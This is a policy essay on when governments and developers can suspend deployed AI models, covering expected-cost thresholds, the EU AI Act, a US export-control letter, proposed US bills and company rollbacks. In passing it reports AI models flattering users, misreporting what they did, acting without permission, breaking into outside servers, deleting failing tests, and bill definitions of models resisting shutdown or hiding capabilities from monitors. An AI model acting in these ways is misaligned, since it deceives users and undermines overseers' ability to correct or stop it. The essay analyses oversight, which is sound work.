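Posner admitted that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors, and he offered his formula as an aid to thinking, not as a new legal standard. Officials can use the threshold the same way, with ranges instead of single figures. If they think *p* is between 10% and 40% and the threshold is between 1% and 5%, they should suspend the model, even if they disagree about the exact figures. If the ranges overlap, they can see which estimate needs more work. Officials who refuse to estimate anything but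 leave the model on are still implying a view about the risk. With the costs in the example, leaving it on makes sense only if the danger is less than 25% likely.

The rule has a bigger problem with very large losses. If the loss were $50 trillion instead of $50 billion, the threshold would fall to one in 4,000, or 0.025%. The original 2% probability is far above that, so the rule would favour suspending the model before anyone had tested it. Even a clean test would lower the probability only to about 0.4%, which is still above the threshold. By this reasoning, officials could suspend every model of the same kind whatever the tests found.

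Small probabilities can matter. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, thinks it sensible to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, as governments do with terrorism. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. But the same argument can work against a suspension, since someone can always imagine a small chance that the suspended model would have helped prevent a catastrophe. Comparing that guess with a guess that the model would have caused one is not a sound way to decide.

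A reasonable safeguard is to suspend an individual model only if the test result has substantially raised the probability of danger and officials can describe how the harm would come about, with some evidence for each step. If the danger already seemed likely enough to justify a suspension before the test, the concern applies to every model of that kind, and lawmakers should write rules for all of them. This safeguard departs from a strict calculation of expected harm and will sometimes leave a dangerous model in use, but without it anyone could justify a suspension by imagining a bad enough outcome.

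### The risks of stopping

In 2003, Sunstein mainly criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He calls the principle "literally paralyzing" because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so it forbids both. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people feel losses more strongly than missed gains, focus on how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

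This is a good argument against suspending a model whenever there is any sign of danger. The threshold rule accounts for it by including the risks of stopping in *C*, but officials can easily leave some of those risks out. Suppose the model in the example also helps security teams find flaws in their own software, and losing it would lead to $150 million of extra damage from cyberattacks each week. *C* would rise to $250 million and the threshold to 62.5%.

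Officials can also overestimate the losses from a suspension, because the developer has an incentive to exaggerate them. They should count only losses to society as a whole. If a customer instead pays a rival $1 million for equally good service, the developer loses $1 million of sales, but society loses much less.

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) show how a regulator's priorities can distort this balance. In their mathematical model, a regulator who cares more about consumers than about companies' profits investigates too much and bans too many products without proof. They would correct this by limiting the regulator's budget for investigations, using fines, and forbidding bans without proof of harm when the expected harm is moderate. But they find that the regulator should be able to ban a product without proof when the expected harm is large.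 The threshold rule likewise requires less evidence as the possible harm grows.

### False alarms and credibility

Alaga and Schuett worry about "wolf cries". If developers keep pausing over dangers that never appear, people may ignore a later warning that is justified. This is a serious problem for a regulator that acts on the result of a single test. In the example, 49 of every 65 flagged models are safe, so a regulator that suspended them all would be wrong about three times out of four.

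Requiring two independent positive tests would reduce the share of alarms that are false to about 16%. But the regulator would then miss about seven of the 20 dangerous models, compared with four if it acted on one positive test. A short pause for retesting avoids some of this trade-off, especially if the regulator announces it as a check, because reporting a negative retest is easier than admitting that a declared emergency never existed.

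Officials can also include lost credibility in the calculation, which, unlike the loss of service, occurs only when the alarm is false. If each week of a false alarm did $100 million of damage to the regulator's reputation, the threshold in the example would rise from 25% to 40%. The risk to credibility is a reason to want better evidence, but officials should not let embarrassment outweigh a large danger.

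Alaga and Schuett note that a company could also dishonestly trigger a joint pause to hold back its rivals. They recommend transparent testing and whistleblower protection. An independent retest would also help, because the company would then have to fool two teams.

### The incentive to test

If finding a danger leads to a suspension, a developer may prefer not to look. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a suspension would cost its developer $100 million a week for three weeks. If the developer looks, it will find any flaw, so looking costs it $30 million on average. If it doesn't look, outsiders have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, so its average cost is $15 million, leaving aside any harm to other people.

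Figueroa and colleagues model a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms, with a regulator that can act only after launch. They find that rules which lead the regulator to make efficient decisions remove the company's incentive to investigate. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so proving harm would only get the company fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the company can show how harmful it is, but the fines for a known harm then take all the profit.

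That conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI, because the analysis is mainly about products that companies cannot easily change. An AI developer that finds a flaw early can often retrain the model or add a filter before anyone else notices, so it has a good reason to look for flaws. The analysis fits better when nobody knows how to repair the flaw.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study a regulator that keeps learning about a product after launch and withdraws it once the probability that it is good falls too low. They find that making companies pay for harm can discourage the research needed to bring out useful products. They recommend lenient standards for approving and withdrawing products that would greatly benefit people other than their makers. This supports requiring somewhat more evidence before suspending very useful models, though it concerns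 research before launch more than the search for flaws afterwards.

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are hard to undo and whose effects become known only once they are under way. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Such a promise would give an AI developer certainty, but it would be unwise while testers keep making important discoveries about models after release.

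A better solution is to treat developers more leniently if they report flaws themselves than if they wait for someone else to do it. In the example above, if a developer that reported its own flaw faced only one week of suspension, looking for flaws would cost it $10 million on average, less than the $15 million for not looking. Regulators can also require certain tests, give outsiders access so that flaws are harder to hide, and reserve penalties for concealment. They should reduce penalties and paperwork before they shorten the suspension, because a flaw is just as dangerous when its developer reports it.

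Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. They also expect the threat of a pause to help, because the simplest way to avoid one is to build a model that passes.

### Waiting for the first injury

The alternative is to leave a model on until it hurts someone. By then there is much less doubt that the danger is real, and nobody has to argue about what a test means. This can work well when the harm is spread across many small incidents. If a model did $500 million of damage a week through thousands of small frauds, the victims would probably reveal the problem within days, and officials could still prevent most of the damage.

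The danger in the example is different because all the harm comes at once. Even if the danger is real, there is a 77% chance that nothing will happen in the first six months, so six months without an incident would lower the probability that it is real only from 24.6% to about 20%. One negative retest would lower it to 6% within a week. A record without incidents, like the one that reassured METR's reviewers about Claude Opus 4.6, is therefore weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, even though it is good evidence against frequent harm.

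Officials who wait for proof in such a case are accepting the first catastrophe, because suspending the model afterwards can prevent only the next one. In the example, leaving the model on for a year without a retest would carry about a 10% chance of losing $50 billion. Alaga and Schuett argue for acting sooner because "pausing turns would-be catastrophes into warning shots". They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The respondents were not considering a particular model or the cost of pausing it, so the survey shows support for the principle more than for any actual suspension.

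Sunstein observes that politicians may delay a precaution unjustifiably when its costs are immediate and its benefits lie in the distant future. An official who prefers to wait should therefore have to say which smaller harms would appear first, and who is looking for them. There may be many such signs if the danger is a stolen password or a bad piece of code, but there may be none before the outbreak if it is an engineered virus.

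## Who can order a suspension, and what they must prove

A developer can switch off its own hosted model at any time, but a government needs a law that allows it to order a suspension. That law determines which official can give the order, what evidence the official needs and how the developer can object. The European Union has written such a law for advanced AI models. In June the United States used export controls, which Congress designed for goods and technology leaving the country. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since drafted more specific powers.

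### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself, with or without an alert, and to appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties under the act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the current text on its *Article 93* page. A request to restrict a model until its developer repairs it would amount to a suspension.

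The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. The act does not define that phrase. In ordinary language, "serious" describes how bad the harm could be, and "substantiated" means there is evidence others can examine. A jailbreak that the AI Office had reproduced and documented would probably qualify if it gave users access to a dangerous capability, but an alarming phone call from another company would not. "Concern" is a weaker word than "finding", so the Commission does not have to prove that harm is likely.

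The clause on withdrawal does not repeat this condition. It lets the Commission request a withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission needs less evidence to take a model off the market than to ask for a better filter. EU judges would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a withdrawal does far more damage than a filter. The Commission would be wise to finish an evaluation before requesting a withdrawal.

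Neither clause requires harm to have occurred. The act's definition of systemic risk covers both actual and reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety and security, so a test finding can be enough.

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Otherwise the developer has a right to be heard before the Commission acts, and normally gets at least ten working days to reply, unless the danger is too urgent. A developer can challenge a binding measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

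The AI Office spent the year before August in technical talks with developers because it could not yet enforce anything. It still regards such talks as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), and keeps its formal powers for cases that talks cannot settle. Wilson Sonsini thought it hard to predict how the office would use those powers. Models that went on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the act already applies in full to a model as recent as Fable 5 but not to some older models still in use.

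### The export-control letter

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. They take effect without public consultation, and the government does not publish them. But Just Security found no precedent for a letter this broad, which covered every foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

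The letter cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One regulates exports for military intelligence in a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent, and it also covered people from all other countries, such as Canada and Japan. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets officials impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

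Neither provision required Lutnick to publish evidence or show that harm was likely. Officials could therefore act on a test finding, or on something weaker, as long as using the model counted as an export.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Suppose a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to check some code. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But the engineer receives only Fable 5's answer, not the model itself.

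Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might want to control. The model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who could fix the problem, but not ordinary users, who never get the weights. The model's answers are harder to fit under export law. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code could be such information. The case for applying export law to access to the running model is the most doubtful.

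The Commerce Department's rules make it hard to call access an export. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because potential access alone reveals nothing about the technology. It has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. It also does not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology from abroad. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

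The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the same is true of every hosted model, and the rule on compiled programs suggests that the possibility of copying a model with great effort is not enough. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) defends the order more broadly. It argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that the system exists to govern things like frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses.

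The government's best argument is probably that some answers are themselves technology. That would justify controls on attack code, but not on help with a French recipe. To ban all foreign use on that ground, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which depends on how serious Amazon's bypass was. Officials did not argue this in the letter, which restricted the models without mentioning particular answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Under the current rules, the critics have the better argument about access.

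Challengers might still lose in court. Cremean (2026) concludes that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. The 2018 act also exempts these decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises its main claim, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other law. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so the case did not settle whether the order was lawful. Most lawsuits move too slowly to correct an order that lasts eighteen days. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the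 case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Even if a court accepted the government's reading, export law would be a poor way to stop a dangerous model, because it restricts only foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but a developer that could would be able to comply with the same letter and keep serving every American, including any who wanted to misuse the model. Greenberg Traurig has advised companies to consider whether they need to check nationality.

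R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down a model over any reported vulnerability, no matter who reports it. Judging by the June letter, the government can at least act as if it has that power until a court rules otherwise.

### California and New York

State AI safety laws mostly require disclosure. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws, and says the Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill, SB 315, which adds independent audits. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it does not authorize officials to take a model offline for failing a test. RAISE takes much the same approach.

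SB 53 could still put indirect pressure on a developer. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions and then kept it running could face a fine of up to $1 million. But the company writes the promise itself and can word it to leave plenty of discretion.

Even these duties may not last, because a draft federal law could override all three states' frontier-developer laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (June 2026).

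### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop an AI model, cut off particular users or take other proportionate action. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill would apply to hosted AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

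The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.

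Only the last kind requires harm. The third kind is so broad that it might cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, although ordering it shut down for that would hardly be proportionate.

None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A press account on Lieu's website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), says the power covers systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is much narrower. If a tester found that a model on sale would guide anyone through building a biological weapon, the secretary could not order the model offline. If a test showed a model regularly deceiving its overseers, the secretary could not act until the model did the same in ordinary use.

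Test evidence has a smaller role elsewhere in the bill. The secretary must consider requiring companies to keep graduated responses ready, from slowing a model down to replacing it with an earlier version, in case there is evidence of "a credible risk" of a covered incident. Such a rule might require a company to be able to respond to a bad test result, but the secretary could not order the company to respond.

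The exclusion might also cover the incidents that prompted the bill. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), Lieu cites break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. But the models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises, so a developer could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The government could answer that another company's servers are not the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. The government's reading is more sensible, since the exclusion presumably exists to protect tests that stay contained, but Congress should write that reading into the bill.

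The bill does not specify how strong the secretary's evidence must be. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and could treat five days of silence as a refusal. It could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not pause the order, and disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

Critics worry more about the kill switch itself than about the evidence for using it. The headline of a 2026 *Washington Examiner* article sums up their objection: *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. Lieu and Moran partly anticipated this objection. Their bill tells officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it suggests moving operations to a backup system. These provisions address the harm from a shutdown but not the risk of someone hijacking the switch.

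### Anthropic's two proposals

Days before it lost Fable 5, Anthropic asked that governments be given the power to block dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's June framework would let them stop or deter the deployment of a model that poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Rozenshtein quotes an essay in which Amodei argued that such decisions should rely on third-party assessment and that the law should protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

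Under that wording, a test finding could be enough, because "significant" describes how likely or how large a danger is, and testers can offer evidence on both.

Anthropic later circulated a draft bill among a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the bill's conditions. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order the suspension, and no other agency could suspend a model.

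Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). This matters most when experts disagree, because the judge would have to decide which side's experts were right. The judges in the aldrin case only had to decide whether the EPA had substantial evidence. The government could easily lose if it relied on a new kind of test with no settled way to estimate risk from the results.

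The draft also requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model on. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to overlook that harm. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a model than it is now, because state courts and legislatures could no longer suspend one over catastrophic risk.

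After the June order, it is easy to see why Anthropic wants a judge. The draft would have required officials to explain to someone independent what Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 could not, and judging by the public evidence, they would have failed. But the same procedure would apply to a model that really was dangerous. Although federal judges can act within days in an emergency, the department would first have to assemble a detailed case about a technology that its own experts might have only just tested.

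Anthropic has defended the draft while promising to change some of it. A spokesperson said that it contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, calls it a translation of the June framework into legislative language and admits that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints Cimino's response and finds it inadequate. "Translation" seems the wrong word, because the draft replaces a significant risk with an imminent one, and a risk can be large and well documented without being imminent.

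### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its casualty and damage figures are the same as in Anthropic's draft, but the secretary could act without going to court.

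The bill would let the secretary suspend a model in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and can take effect before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the situation at that time.

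If the secretary suspends a model on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate", but it places the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of pesticide law.

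Until a final order replaced the provisional one, a court could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The developer could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. An eighteen-day suspension like Fable 5's would therefore end before a judge could examine the evidence. The developer could ask the secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days, but the secretary would be the same official who had imposed it.

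Two other features would have helped in June. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. An order can also be partial. For example, the secretary could allow a model to run only with a certain safeguard.

The definition of catastrophic risk addresses the argument over rival models, but not clearly. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer could not use this exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything GPT-5.5 offers its customers is publicly available. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would therefore depend on which clause a judge found more important.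 The exclusion seems a better guide to what the drafters wanted, which was to compare models with a world without AI.

The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another law for that purpose. This would probably block a repeat of the June letter if officials again cited a dangerous jailbreak. It might not if they said they were worried about Chinese access, or gave no reason. The rule applies to actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court would have to work out the officials' real reason.

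Some dangerous models could fall outside the bill because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June framework. Officials could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, singles out its emergency power as unique. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors present the bill as a risk-based national framework. It would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill would not stop states from suspending a model.

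A post on the forum LessWrong objects in its title that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A weak office would be a serious problem, because the secretary has 45 days to turn a suspicion into a finding and needs people who can run and interpret tests. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official. The bill requires a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, so a secretary who dislikes technical scrutiny has a reason not to publish any.

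### What "imminent" does to test evidence

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend on the word "imminent", but test results rarely show when harm will happen. Testers might find, for example, that a universal jailbreak lets novices get accurate help with a dangerous virus from a popular model, while nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. The first attempt might come next week or in three years.

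If "imminent" means that the harm itself is likely soon, this evidence doesn't meet the standard. The hypothetical model in the cost calculation has a 1% weekly chance of causing a $50 billion loss if the danger is real. Two independent positive tests made it 84% likely that the danger was real, which clearly justified a suspension, yet the chance of a disaster during the 45 days of a provisional order would be only about 5%. Even if the danger were certainly real, it would take more than a year for a disaster to become more likely than not. A judge who asked whether harm was likely soon would therefore leave the model running, despite an expected loss of $420 million a week.

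The FRONTIER Act supports a different reading. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which does not require the harm itself to be close. The jailbreak would arguably be enough to meet this definition, because a model that anyone can use today to get help with a virus poses a present risk, no matter when an attack might come.

Developers would have a strong reply, because every risky model already in use presents its risk now. If that is all "imminent" means, the word adds almost nothing for deployed models, and judges usually assume that legislators included a word for a reason. Anthropic's draft is open to the same dispute. A fuller definition of the term in either bill could prevent it.

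Pesticide law offers a workable definition of an imminent hazard. The judges in the aldrin case counted exposure during the cancellation hearings as imminent harm. For an AI model, the equivalent of exposure would be an attacker getting usable instructions. If that was likely to happen before a slower procedure could finish, the hazard would be imminent, even if the attack itself was a year away. To show this, officials would need evidence about how many people were trying to get such help, and a developer's monitoring can supply some of it.

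This definition works less well when no slower procedure exists. The EPA could refuse to suspend a pesticide and still cancel it later, so finding a hazard "not imminent" only meant that the manufacturer could keep selling its product during the hearings. If Congress gave officials an emergency power over AI but no ordinary way to remove a dangerous model, the same finding could leave the model in use until someone is hurt.

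A strict legal standard would stop an official who dislikes a company from using any alarming test result to suspend its model. Other limits would also prevent this, with less risk of missing a danger. Congress could require evidence for each step from the test result to the harm, an independent retest within a week or two, and an early end to the order if the retest failed to support it.

Some test findings indicate how soon harm may occur. A known rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use shows how soon to expect the next case, and a jailbreak is more urgent once someone has posted it online. Harm is hardest to call imminent when the only evidence is a capability finding, because the timing depends entirely on what other people decide to do.

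The FRONTIER Act's two stages best fit how evidence develops after an alarming test, since officials can act on a preliminary result but need better evidence to continue. The Act's 45 days are too long for a simple jailbreak, which testers can usually check in about a week. The June letter required too little evidence, and under the AI Kill Switch Act even excellent evidence would not count if it came from a test.

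| Law or proposal | Who orders a suspension | What they must show | Whether a test finding can be enough | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | That it is necessary and appropriate; for lesser measures, a serious and substantiated concern | Yes | EU courts |
| US export-control letter, existing law | Commerce Department | A national-security reason to control an export, without publishing evidence | Yes, if using the model is an export | Courts, on narrow grounds |
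| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No official has an emergency power | Does not apply | No | Does not apply |
| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Secretary of homeland security | That a covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | No | Reconsideration by the secretary; D.C. Circuit |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Only if the judge considers the risk imminent | A judge hears the case before any order |
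| FRONTIER Act, provisional order, bill | Commerce secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Probably | Hearing at the department; courts only on constitutional grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, final order, bill | Commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons | Probably, if a present risk counts as imminent | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |

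## Carrying out a suspension and lifting it

Developers usually act before governments because they see the evidence first and don't need permission to switch off a hosted model. Even when officials order a suspension, the developer's staff have to carry it out. They know which customers depend on the model and what could replace it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

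OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

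OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend watching how people used it. By Sunday, users' feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night it changed the background instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, partly because engineers had to keep the service stable. By Wednesday, Willison (2025) was calling the episode a big story and had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

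Strictly speaking, OpenAI withdrew an update rather than suspending a model, since it had no plan to bring that version back. The rollback also disrupted users unusually little, because they kept a working ChatGPT throughout and the replacement was a model they had been using the week before. OpenAI identified no injured user in its account, but the decisive evidence came from real use, and the only warning before launch was the testers' unease. The company has since promised to let such impressions block a launch even when the measurements look good.

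### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

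Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supports the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also says OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI did not need to settle that question before deciding, because holding a model back is much less disruptive than removing one that people already use.

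In the invented cost calculation, a suspension that cost $100 million a week was worthwhile only if the danger was at least 25% likely. If the model has not been launched, customers still have its predecessor and lose only the improvements. If that loss costs $20 million a week, the threshold falls to 5%, so the same test result could justify holding a model back but not removing it after launch. Customers don't have to rewrite software or find a substitute overnight, and the developer can keep testing without pressure from them to restore service. The developer may still lose sales to rivals, but it would also lose them during a suspension.

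### What companies have promised

In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve companies' safety policies. Much of the wording is about launches. OpenAI, for example, promised not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Staff could reasonably apply that rule to a model found after launch to exceed the threshold, but the rule includes no procedure for removing the model.

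Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more explicit. It required the company to reassess existing models as methods of drawing out their abilities improved. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide immediately, the company would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If those were inadequate, it promised to "de-deploy the model and replace it" with a less capable one. The original could return once it met the safeguard standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model.

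Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains the promise to de-deploy. Instead, it says the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Anthropic could meet that commitment by considering a pause and deciding to keep the model deployed.

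Anthropic still commits more firmly to delaying development and deployment if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will do the same if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. But these commitments cover only models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. For less capable models, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. If a filter on one of these models broke, Anthropic would therefore have to repair it, but would not necessarily have to suspend the model.

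Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. This argument is serious for capabilities that rivals share, but much less persuasive when only one company's model has the flaw. Anthropic could have kept the old promise for flaws of that kind.

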